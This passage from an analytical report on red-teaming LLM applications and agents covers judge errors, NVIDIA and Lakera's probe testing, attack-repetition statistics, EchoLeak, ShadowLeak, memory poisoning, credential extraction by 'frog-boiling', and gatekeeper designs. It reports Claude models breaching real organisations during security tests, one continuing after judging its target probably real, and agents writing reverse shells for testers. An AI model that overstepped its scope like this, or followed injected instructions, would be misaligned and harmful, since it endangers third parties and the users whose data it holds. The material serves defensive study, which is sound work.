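Errors of this kind have appeared in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one model's particular way of giving a safe answer for a successful attack, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, the judge counted some replies as harmful that contained only a special marker. The remedy is to have people label a sample of the replies and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and type of attack. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem in the 46% and 60% example.

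### Measuring inside an agent's workflow

Even a perfect judge can't tell why an attack failed from the final reply alone. Suppose a tester plants a hostile document in a RAG system and the attack fails. The software may never have retrieved the document, or may have ranked it too low to use. The model may also have read the document's instruction and ignored it. Only this last case is evidence of the model's resistance.

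To separate these possibilities, NVIDIA and Lakera, an AI security company, developed Agent Red Teaming via Probes, a method described in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025). The method treats the agent as a graph in which models, tools and data stores pass information to one another. An injection probe inserts hostile text at one point in the graph, for instance just after retrieval, as though the software had fetched it. Evaluation probes then measure the attack's effect at several later points. Each test scenario specifies where the text enters, what the attacker wants, where to measure and how to score the result from 0 to 1.

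The case study was NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches the web and a user's documents, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. The team used two research tasks, one on cystic fibrosis with 43 medical papers and one on Amazon's finances with 92 documents. It wrote 22 scenarios, eight with attacks typed by the user and 14 with attacks hidden in retrieved material. For each scenario it prepared 21 attacks and ran each attack five times, which gave 22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs. It took measurements at three points in each run, producing 6,930 scores.

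Expert testers first wrote strong attacks for every scenario, which also confirmed that each scenario's goal was achievable. Lakera's attack-writing agent then produced variations of these attacks. Ghosh and colleagues consider it essential to tailor attacks to the application, because ready-made collections lack context and can make an agent look safer than it is.

In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded fully. The average score for attacks in retrieved material fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, so the later steps removed some of the hostile content. The paper says the two later steps reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but reductions that large would have left a score of about 0.04. The scores make sense if 68% and 65% are the shares of risk remaining after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

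For attacks typed by the user, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.44. Ghosh and colleagues call this amplification, but the evidence for it is weak. On a random sample of 99 final reports, human labellers gave an average score of 0.30 and the judge gave 0.27, a difference larger than the rise. The judge matched the labellers' score exactly in 76.8% of cases and came within half a point in 98%. This is accurate enough to detect a fall from 0.38 to 0.17, but probably not a rise of 0.02.

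The method also doesn't measure how often the agent would retrieve an attacker's document. The testers insert the hostile text directly after retrieval, so they measure only how often an attack works once the agent has read it. If the agent would retrieve the document in one search out of ten, the risk per search is a tenth of the measured rate. This would matter little for the shopping assistant, since anyone can post a review of a popular raincoat and expect the assistant to read it.

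The choice of agent limits the findings too. AI-Q follows a fixed sequence and its tools can only search, so the study couldn't test whether an attacker could make an agent spend money or delete files. The study also left out attacks spread over several turns of conversation. When the team added a rule against unrelated links and text to the agent's instructions, the average risk in four scenarios fell by about half, but the team didn't measure whether the agent became less useful. At least one attack still succeeded fully in each of the four scenarios, which the average doesn't show.

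NVIDIA published records of 10,796 complete runs, including the inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. About half come from the security tests, with and without defences, and the rest mostly from a separate study of harmful content. Other researchers can use the records to check the scores or try a different judge, but they can't fully reproduce the attacks because Lakera's attack-writing agent is proprietary.

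Lakera has since added a version of the method to NVIDIA's open-source NeMo Agent Toolkit, with a sample retail agent to attack. The software reports the average, lowest and highest scores for each scenario, and developers can rerun it after a change. The sample report covers only the agent's final response, because the retail agent is a single model with one group of tools. Developers of more complicated agents have to choose for themselves where else to measure.

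### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The study ran each attack five times because an agent may resist an attack on one run and fall for it on the next. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It is therefore a serious threat if the attacker can make that many attempts.

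An attacker using indirect injection may not have to repeat the attack. One hostile review can enter the context window in a thousand customers' conversations. If it has a 0.1% chance of working in each, the chance that it works at least once is about 63%.

The same formula explains why success rates are hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on only 31%. The first method made 392 attempts at each request, and the second made one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers then sent unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88% with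 a slightly different judge, so repetition may explain much of its apparent effectiveness. These tests used models outside any application, but an application's success rate is just as hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

An average can also hide which attacks are dangerous. Two applications, each tested with 100 different attacks, could both have an average success rate of 2%, even if every attack works 2% of the time against the first, while two attacks always work against the second and the other 98 never do. If the testers run each attack 100 times, about 87 attacks will succeed at least once against the first application, but only two against the second. The second application's developers have two specific flaws to fix, while the first's have a general weakness. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running every attack many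 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and calculating its success rate separately. A real attacker with limited time is also more likely to discover an attack with a high success rate.

A run of failed attacks provides some reassurance, but less than it may seem to. If 100 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is just under 3%, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p. If the true rate were higher, 100 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1%. At a 0.1% success rate, the hostile review in the example above would still have a 63% chance of reaching someone.

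Testers can seldom make 3,000 attempts to attack an agent. Ghosh and colleagues say methods that depend on very large numbers of attempts are unsustainable for agents like AI-Q, because each run is slow and expensive. If testers run each attack only five times, one that works 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing every time.

All these figures assume that p stays the same and that no attempt affects another. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by learning from each reply. If the chance of success stays at 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success. If it rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1% to 10%, the total is about 43%. The upper bound has the same problem because one hundred failures with a fixed set of attacks give a bound only for that set, not for new attacks that someone writes after studying why those failed.

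The assumption can also fail in the defender's favour. If ordinary code stops the assistant from buying anything without the customer's confirmation, no number of attempts to get round the model will produce an unconfirmed purchase. Monitoring can also help if the shop notices the early attempts and closes the attacker's account. Testers should therefore report which barrier stopped an attack, as well as how many times the attack failed.

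### Keeping the test contained

Running large numbers of automated attacks is risky because the attacking software may reach systems outside the test. Ghosh and colleagues say such tests should run in an air-gapped sandbox, which has no connection to outside networks. In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed what had happened when their isolation failed.

On July 21, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

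All three breaches happened in exercises run by Irregular, an outside testing company, in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's domain. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company and got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points. In another, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a third model scanned about 9,000 online targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

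Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings and were not pursuing goals of their own. That fairly describes most of what happened, although Anthropic stands to benefit from the distinction. It fits the first incident less well, because Anthropic also says the model continued after deciding that it was probably attacking a real system. In some runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

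The incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, roughly one in 23,500. A team that watched a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, after adding more monitoring. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. Testers therefore can't rely on the victims to tell them an exercise has gone wrong.

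Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs of internet access. It promised closer monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on its partners' infrastructure, and it urged other labs to review their own tests. It made these commitments within days of the discovery, too early to show whether the new checks work.

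The incidents occurred in tests of what models can do as attackers, not in engagements against LLM applications. The practical lessons still apply, because application testers increasingly use models to write and adapt attacks, and the agents they test may have working tools. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. A sentence in the prompt saying there is no internet access provides no protection. Fictional targets need names that can't belong to anyone. The agent's instructions should also state which systems are in scope; Anthropic's set no limits on where Claude could look.

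Sandboxing makes some tests less realistic. Testers of the shopping assistant want to know whether a customer's address would leave the system, but a sandbox has no outside server to receive it. They can put their own server inside the sandbox and use invented customers. If they post hostile reviews on the live site, real shoppers' assistants may read them.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues studied 104 research papers and six publicly reported red-teaming exercises, on models and chatbots from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what the testers should publish. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of failure because it was easy to produce. Two exercises lasted six or seven months. All six exercises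 revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of harmful output in only three cases.

In the review's best-known phrase, some uses of red teaming "verge on security theater", a show of protection that provides little of it. Feffer and colleagues are criticizing the use of red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety. They think the exercises themselves are worth doing, since each of the six found failures that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

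The charge has less force against application security than against content testing. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech. Feffer and colleagues put leaks of private information in a separate group of harms that are unacceptable in any context. If a stranger's review causes the assistant to send out a customer's address, the shop and the testers will hardly need to debate whether the attack succeeded.

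Practitioners' methods also address some of the complaints about vague goals. Microsoft's ontology requires testers to name the system, the actor, the weakness and the impact, and NCC Group's white-box approach gives them a diagram to check their coverage against. Microsoft's paper acknowledges, however, that the field hasn't settled how to standardise its practices and communicate its findings. The paper reports the number of operations but not the hours spent or the number of attacks that failed. Without those figures, an outsider can't apply the arithmetic above or tell a thorough search from a brief one.

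*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the systems and organisations around them. In its view, red teaming should begin when someone first proposes a product, by asking whether it needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the product is retired. The paper warns that without a process for turning findings into improvements, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

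Testing whole applications, as Microsoft, NVIDIA and NCC Group do, addresses part of this criticism. Reviewing the architecture before attacking it addresses a little more, particularly if the developers can still change the design. But most published engagements tested products that were already built, and at that stage a tester can't easily ask whether the shop should have given its assistant a purchase tool. Expanding red teaming to include every critical question about a product, from conception to retirement, would also make the term even harder to define, which was Feffer and colleagues' original complaint. It seems more useful to keep the term for adversarial testing and call the earlier discussions something else, such as design review.

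Better procedure can't remove the conflicts of interest described earlier. Feffer and colleagues suggest combining internal and external testers and requiring disclosure of what the testers advised and what the company did. NVIDIA and Lakera have partly done this by releasing their test records, which lets outsiders inspect individual failures and dispute the scores. But the records cover a research assistant that NVIDIA already offered as an open-source example. Companies may be less willing to publish the same detail about products that hold customers' data.

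## Weaknesses that recur across engagements

Microsoft, NVIDIA and NCC Group have each published the weaknesses their testers keep finding. NVIDIA has the longest series. Harang's August 2024 talk covered problems his team had seen in deployed systems. In October 2025, NVIDIA named its three most significant findings. In July 2026, based on six months of testing, it listed four failures it typically saw in agents that proved exploitable.

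In June 2026, Microsoft described patterns from twelve months of engagements against deployed agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the company's April 2025 whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, includes measurements of an attack on an email assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues, also at Microsoft, report flaws in ordinary software, as does the company's 2024 conference talk *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*. At Black Hat in August 2025, Brauchler showed what NCC Group's testers had achieved but withheld most of the details.

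| Weakness | Who reports it | Kind of system | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running model-written code or commands without isolation | Harang, 2024; NVIDIA, 2025; NVIDIA, 2026 | Data-analysis tools, agents | The attacker runs programs on the host |
| Faulty read permissions on stored documents | Harang, 2024; NVIDIA, 2025 | RAG applications | Users see confidential documents |
| Broad write access to stored documents | Harang, 2024; NVIDIA, 2025 | RAG applications | Outsiders influence answers or start a data theft |
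| Live links and images in replies | Harang, 2024; NVIDIA, 2025 | Chat applications | Private data reaches an outside server |
| No access control on the agent | NVIDIA, 2026 | Mostly agents connected to a chat service | Colleagues misuse someone else's credentials |
| No limit on outbound connections | NVIDIA, 2026 | The same agents | The attacker removes data or controls the host directly |
| Secrets in plain text | Microsoft, 2024; NVIDIA, 2026 | Copilot source code, agents | The attacker can log in elsewhere |
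| Indirect injection and poisoned memory | Bryan and colleagues, 2025; Microsoft, 2026 | Agents with memory | One message affects later sessions |
| Disclosure of tools and instructions | Microsoft, 2026 | Agents | The attacker can plan further steps |
| Bypass of human approval | Microsoft, 2026 | Agents | Harmful actions go ahead without effective review |
| Ordinary software flaws | Harang, 2024; Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025 | All kinds | Varies, from data leaks to extra privileges |

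### Running code that a model wrote

Many data-analysis assistants answer a question by having the model write a short program, which the application then runs. If a user asks for a chart of monthly sales, for example, the model writes the Python code that draws it. NVIDIA repeatedly found applications that passed such code to `exec` or `eval`, functions that run text as code inside the application. An attacker who can influence the model's input can try to make it write code of the attacker's choosing. Running that code on the server is called remote code execution, and without isolation the code may be able to read everything the application can read or take over the server.

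One application that Harang described used a guardrail to check whether each question was on topic and accepted only a limited subset of Python. But it returned the model's intermediate results to the user, including the guardrail's output, which presumably helped the testers refine their attack. The restricted Python still gave indirect access to a module that controls the operating system. The testers built a single prompt with a separate part to get past each layer, and the last part ran a command on the server. Harang's short-term remedy was to block the release. A year later, Lynch and Harang presented an attack with the same layered structure on PandasAI, an open-source data-analysis library. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the PandasAI flaw as CVE-2024-12366.

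Developers often introduce this weakness gradually. NVIDIA says developers may first use these functions to draw plots, then extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis. The call can also be deep inside a library, where a developer who only wanted charts may not notice it.

Developers usually give agents a command line on purpose, because one general tool can do the work of many specific ones. They may add a second model to review the commands, or a list of permitted commands, but NVIDIA found that both offer limited protection. A coding agent needs to install packages and run tests, which means executing code that someone else may have written. A reviewing model tends to approve these commands because they are a normal part of the job.

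Lynch and Harang demonstrated how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker publishes a package that runs hostile code during installation, then proposes adding it to an open-source project's list of required packages. A developer asks an agent to test the proposed changes, and the agent installs the package. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to do anything that looks malicious.

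Removing the command line doesn't always solve the problem. NVIDIA points out that an agent with permission to write files may be able to change a start-up script or another program's configuration, so that another program later runs what the agent wrote.

NCC Group and Microsoft have reported similar results in less detail. One of Brauchler's examples was remote code execution that reached an internal cloud environment. Microsoft's talk described code execution through a jailbreak of Code Interpreter, a feature that runs model-written programs. It also described a simple jailbreak that could have deleted tables from a production database connected to Copilot.

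### Documents that the wrong people can read or write

NVIDIA commonly found RAG applications that let users read information from documents they weren't allowed to open. In some cases, the permissions were wrong in the original source, such as a company wiki, and the application copied the error. In others, the application collected the documents through an account with too much access and failed to reproduce the individual permissions. Delays in updating permissions also caused leaks, because the application could keep using the old ones after someone had restricted a document.

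These mistakes are common because, as Harang puts it, people are "terrible at setting and maintaining permissions". They also matter more once an assistant can search everything. A salary spreadsheet open to the whole company may do little harm for years if nobody knows where it is, but a RAG system may find it the first time someone asks what a colleague earns. The team building the assistant may not consider old wiki permissions its responsibility.

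Brauchler showed an application that revealed administrator, root and default passwords through RAG. He doesn't explain in his slides how the passwords entered the store or whether a permission error was involved. CSO, a magazine for security managers, reported that the passwords came from a customer's system and that NCC Group's testers obtained them easily.

Information can also leak through refusals and logs. Harang described a guardrail that blocked any mention of a secret project. When a user guessed the wrong name, the assistant replied that it had found nothing, but when the user guessed correctly, it refused to discuss the subject, which confirmed the name. Logs may contain long extracts from the documents that the application fetched. In Harang's example, someone uses an assistant to summarise private notes on job candidates, and the logging system stores both the notes and the summary.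 Anyone who can read the logs can then read the notes, even without permission to open the original files.

Write access causes a different problem because it lets outsiders plant indirect injections. Harang demonstrated this by silently sharing a Google document with the victim. NVIDIA says that an attacker can aim such text at a narrow topic or one person, which makes it extremely hard to detect. The harm ranges from a false answer to the theft of the user's documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used indirect injection in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data.

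Developers can't always fix this by restricting who may write. A useful email assistant has to read messages from strangers, so NVIDIA says some of the protection must come from other parts of the application.

### Replies that send data out

The image leak described for the shopping assistant is a common finding in real applications. NVIDIA credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with publicising the method in mid-2023, and its testers were still finding the weakness in October 2025. A link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it, and its label can hide where it leads.

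Developers allow links and images because these make replies easier to use. Filtering the output can help, but the developer has to anticipate every form a link might take.

### EchoLeak as an outside check

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a useful check because none of the three teams reported it. Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files, and researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal that information by sending one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the attack using Aim's published account.

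Copilot retrieved the email from the victim's inbox to answer a question the victim had asked. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put sensitive data from its context window into an image address. The victim's software requested the image automatically, which sent the data out. Researchers describe the attack as "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

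Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack got past each one. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email was worded like a normal request to its human recipient. A filter removed external links in the usual format but missed an alternative format. The browser blocked images from unapproved websites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch an outside address for the attacker. Copilot still placed the stranger's email and the company's private information in the same context window.

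Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed the fix in May, and Aim published its findings on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

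Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection used to steal data from a production AI system. This claim seems too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A hostile email made the assistant search the inbox and put the results in a link, which the victim had to click. Software developer Simon Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks seen in "a dozen different products". Aim makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but the attack on Google's Bard described earlier also sent data out through an image address.

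The case supports NVIDIA's account of how these leaks happen, because it combined an inbox that strangers can write to with a reply that triggers a network request. It also shows the limits of internal testing. Microsoft's 2024 talk listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products its AI Red Team had examined, yet researchers from another company reported this flaw in January 2025.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, didn't need the victim's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email whose hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the agent's server, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might have shown no sign of the theft. Rules on which images a browser may load wouldn't have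 prevented the theft. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

### Agents that accept instructions from anyone

Missing access control was the most common failure in NVIDIA's agent assessments. When an agent with one employee's credentials answered everyone on the internal network, testers could often extract those credentials and use them directly. NVIDIA doesn't explain why access control was missing. Developers may think the company network is enough protection, although employees normally have different permissions within it.

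Credentials are vulnerable partly because developers follow advice written for other software. Programs often receive passwords as environment variables, values the operating system gives them when they start, so that nobody has to save the passwords to disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in the environment. But an agent with a command line can print the variables, and command-line programs often store login tokens in predictable places.

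Unrestricted network access makes the damage worse because an attacker can send data out or open a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands directly. NVIDIA's testers often posed as administrators or claimed to be debugging the system, and one agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. Developers probably leave outbound connections open because agents often need to download packages or read web pages.

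Blocking the network doesn't protect credentials that the agent can still read. When the testers couldn't open a reverse shell, they could often get the credentials through the chat. They asked for tasks that looked legitimate but produced errors, then gradually led the agent to "discover" that the credentials were causing the trouble. NVIDIA calls this approach "frog-boiling". Each request seemed reasonable given the conversation so far.

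Exposed credentials have also been a problem outside company networks. Microsoft cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed copies were leaking credentials, including API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to online services.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An agent with long-term memory can save a hostile instruction and follow it later. To test this, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could respond to an email, ignore it or notify the user, and it decided what to store and when to check its memory.

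The testers first sent an email with an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 ordinary test emails, ten for each of the assistant's three possible actions. The ten that called for a response all concerned internal code and APIs (the interfaces that programs use to communicate). The assistant forwarded private information in four of those ten cases. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory.

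The testers then changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before answering any email, and the success rate rose to more than 80%. A developer might easily make the same change to improve the assistant's replies. The poisoned memory also had no noticeable effect on unrelated emails, so a normal quality check might not reveal it.

The experiment behind these figures was small, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval). The revised prompt also told the assistant to check its memory especially when dealing with code infrastructure, which was the subject of the ten emails. The result shows that better use of memory can make an attack more reliable, but it doesn't establish how often such attacks typically succeed against email assistants.

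Engagements the following year suggest that the problem extends beyond this experiment. Microsoft saw indirect injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", often together. After one successful injection, the agent carried the instruction into later sessions. NVIDIA's testers also changed agents' memories and instruction files by asking the agents to edit them.

Developers add memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves, and asking for confirmation before every update would remove some of that convenience. Bryan and colleagues found that their assistant did not check whether a new memory made sense or came from someone with authority.

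Hostile text can also affect an agent within a single session. Microsoft found that material planted early could bias the agent's later decisions without making any one step look suspicious. To detect this, a monitoring system has to examine the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested couldn't do.

### How weaknesses combine

Microsoft's red team exploited the bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure and observed it at "very high frequency". Indirect injection was its most reliable way into a system. In several engagements, the team combined the two in complete attacks that started with outside content and needed no human involvement after the user first called the agent. An attacker could then steal data or move to other systems.

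Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on details the agent disclosed about itself, such as its tool names, the structure of its instructions or the rules for requesting approval. Testers often got these details just by asking. Developers may underestimate the risk because leaking a simple chatbot's system prompt is usually no more than embarrassing. With an agent, an attacker can use the same information to learn which actions are available and how to request them.

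Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated this on a customer-service agent they built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modelled on a real one. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that the researchers emailed the agent and received replies listing its data sources and tools, then got it to email them customer records. Microsoft blocked those prompts and paid a reward, but Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury argued that an attacker could phrase the same instructions differently.

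Ordinary software flaws often turn an injection into serious damage. Lynch and Harang say that most AI vulnerabilities have an impact only when combined with such flaws. Two of Harang's 2024 examples were in old versions of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications. One let an attacker alter database queries, and the other could make the server contact addresses the attacker chose. In both cases, the application passed the model's output to another program without adequate restrictions.

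Other flaws don't involve manipulating the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues list outdated components, poor error handling, passwords in source code and weak encryption. They also cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing token lengths in the network traffic. Changing the model couldn't have stopped this, because the weakness was in how the services transmitted the text. In a 2024 talk, Microsoft said that prompt injection gets the attention but traditional failures are "still top billing", and gave credentials in Copilot's source code as an example.

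At Black Hat in 2025, Nils Amiet of the security firm Kudelski blamed many of these old mistakes on developers' lack of security knowledge, according to SC Media. His colleague Nathan Hamiel said that people expect AI to do anything and therefore give it access to everything. Brauchler adds that many developers treat guardrails as their main security control. They may then connect a model to powerful functions they would never expose directly to a stranger.

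### From RAG applications to agents

In the RAG applications of 2024, code execution usually came from a component a developer had added for a specific job, such as analysing a table. By 2026, many agents had a general command line. An attacker no longer needed to find an overlooked `eval` statement, because these agents were meant to run commands.

A leaky RAG application mostly exposed documents and conversations, but an agent might hold credentials that work on other systems. The attacker could also keep working after the agent's first reply, through a reverse shell or by changing the agent's memory. Harang had already warned in 2024 about attackers storing instructions in conversation histories, document stores and long-term memory.

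NVIDIA's 2026 list omits images and links in replies, which were among its top three findings nine months earlier. The later list covers agents, many of which could contact outside servers directly, so testers had less need to go through the user's browser. The omission therefore doesn't show that developers have fixed the problem.

The three-step attack that Lynch and Harang described fits both periods. The last step was a database query in older versions of LangChain, an image URL in Copilot and an install command in a coding agent.

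### How much the agreement proves

The teams agree most clearly on indirect injection and code execution, which all three have demonstrated or used in attacks. They agree less on which weakness is most common. NVIDIA ranks missing access control first, while Microsoft ranks the bypass of human approval first, and neither team's top weakness appears in the other's main findings.

Microsoft's and NVIDIA's findings differ partly because the two companies classify failures differently. Suppose a hostile email persuades an agent to run a command, a tired employee approves it, and the command sends files to an outside server. Microsoft might record an indirect injection and an approval bypass, while NVIDIA might record code execution and missing network limits. The systems they tested also differ. NVIDIA mostly tested agents that staff could message through a chat service, whereas Microsoft's summary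 emphasises attacks that arrive in outside content.

Neither company gives counts, and Microsoft doesn't define "high frequency", which could refer to the share of engagements in which testers saw a failure or the share of attempts that succeeded. NVIDIA's list covers only agents that "proved exploitable", so the weaknesses on it may have been just as common in the other agents it tested. In a hypothetical test of 40 agents, eight of the ten that were exploited might have no access control, but so might 24 of the other 30, which is the same proportion. NVIDIA's remark that agents with access control were harder to test suggests that the control does matter, but the company gives no figures for comparison.

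The reports aren't fully independent either. Several of the same people wrote Microsoft's paper on 100 products and its whitepaper on agents, and NVIDIA's publications also share authors. All the teams can read the same public research, so they are likely to look for the same known weaknesses. They also choose what to publish, and a finding that is easy to explain and safe to reveal is more likely to appear in a talk than one that would identify a client or expose an unfixed product.

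Aim, Zenity and Kudelski have shown that the attacks work on other systems, so these weaknesses are unlikely to be peculiar to the three teams' samples. But those companies also sell security services or products, and they too publish their successes, so their cases don't show what proportion of LLM applications are vulnerable. To estimate that, a team would need to choose applications without knowing whether they were vulnerable, test them all for the same weaknesses, and publish its failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

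## Designs that keep untrusted data away from sensitive functions

Many of the attacks described so far succeeded because one model call combined a stranger's text with something valuable, such as private files or a purchase tool. NCC Group's main design advice is that a model that reads untrusted data must not be able to call sensitive functions, and that the application must hide that model's output, for the rest of the conversation, from any model that can call them.

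NCC Group compares an LLM to an overconfident intern who has access to the company's money and is talked into paying an outside firm. Better training would make this less likely, but the company can rule it out only by taking away the intern's access. Many developers nevertheless let a single LLM call every function at any time, whatever it has just read.

### The gatekeeper pattern

Brauchler describes three ways to apply the rule, and thinks the gatekeeper is probably the easiest to build. It has a user-facing model with sensitive functions, a data-facing model with few functions or none, and ordinary backend code that passes work between them. When a request involves outside text, the steps are:

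1. The user-facing model reads the user's message and outputs a request for a task, such as a summary of some reviews.
2. The backend fetches the reviews and gives them to the data-facing model.
3. The data-facing model writes the summary, and the backend shows it to the user.
4. In the conversation history that the user-facing model will reread, the backend saves a placeholder instead of the summary.

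The user-facing model can send instructions to the data-facing model but can't receive free text back. Both can be the same LLM, called with different instructions and tools. The pattern suits an assistant that mostly acts for its user and sometimes has to read text from strangers. An attacker who gets text into the user-facing model's context window can use all of that model's functions, and the application is then no safer than one with a single model.

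The idea predates NCC Group's design articles, which followed its February 2024 article on threat models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model with tools, a quarantined model without them, and a controller written as ordinary software. In his example, the controller fetches an email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model can then have the controller display `$VAR2`, but never reads the summary. Willison's placeholders are more useful than a plain "masked" label because the privileged model can still tell the controller what to do with the hidden text.

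### A malicious review, traced twice

Suppose a customer asks the shopping assistant for a good raincoat, and one review contains instructions to order ten coats and put the customer's address in an image link. The table shows what each model would have in its context window besides the developer's instructions.

| Moment | Single model | Gatekeeper's user-facing model | Gatekeeper's data-facing model |
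| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer asks for advice | All tools, the account record, the question | Purchase tool, a function that requests review summaries, the account record, the question | Not yet running |
| The software fetches the reviews | The same, plus every review | No change | The question and every review, with no purchase tool or account record |
| The customer reads the answer | The same, plus the summary | A placeholder for the summary, plus one coat's product number | Finished |
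| The customer says "buy that one" | The same, plus the new request | The placeholder, the product number and the new request | Not needed |

With a single model, the model that can use the purchase tool also receives the hostile instruction as soon as the software fetches the reviews. It may output an order for ten coats, which the shop's software can't distinguish from a real one. It may also write the image link, since it has the address. Even if it does neither, the review and perhaps the summary stay in its context window, so the delayed attack described earlier is still possible.

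With the gatekeeper, the instruction reaches a model that can't buy anything and doesn't have the address. If that model writes something that looks like an order, the backend treats it as part of the summary. When the customer decides to buy, the user-facing model receives only the product number, and the backend can ask the customer to confirm the order.

The reviewer can still make the data-facing model write a false summary or recommend the wrong coat. Brauchler considers an incorrect summary the worst result, and says that users are not at serious risk from prompt injection. That is too optimistic if the summary can include links or persuade people to do something unwise. Willison warns that a hijacked quarantined model might tell users to copy private data and paste it into an attacker's website. The shop could reduce this risk by displaying summaries as plain text, but they could still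 contain plausible lies.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to limit false summaries. One of its ten case studies is a program that recommends products from reviews but can't buy them. In the paper's "map-reduce" design, a separate model call reads each review and can only tick fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code adds up the ticks. If 120 of 200 reviews praise a coat's price, adding one dishonest review can raise the share only from 60% to 60.2%, whatever instructions it contains. The drawback is that someone has to choose the categories in advance and may leave out the one the customer cares about. An attacker could still post a hundred dishonest reviews.

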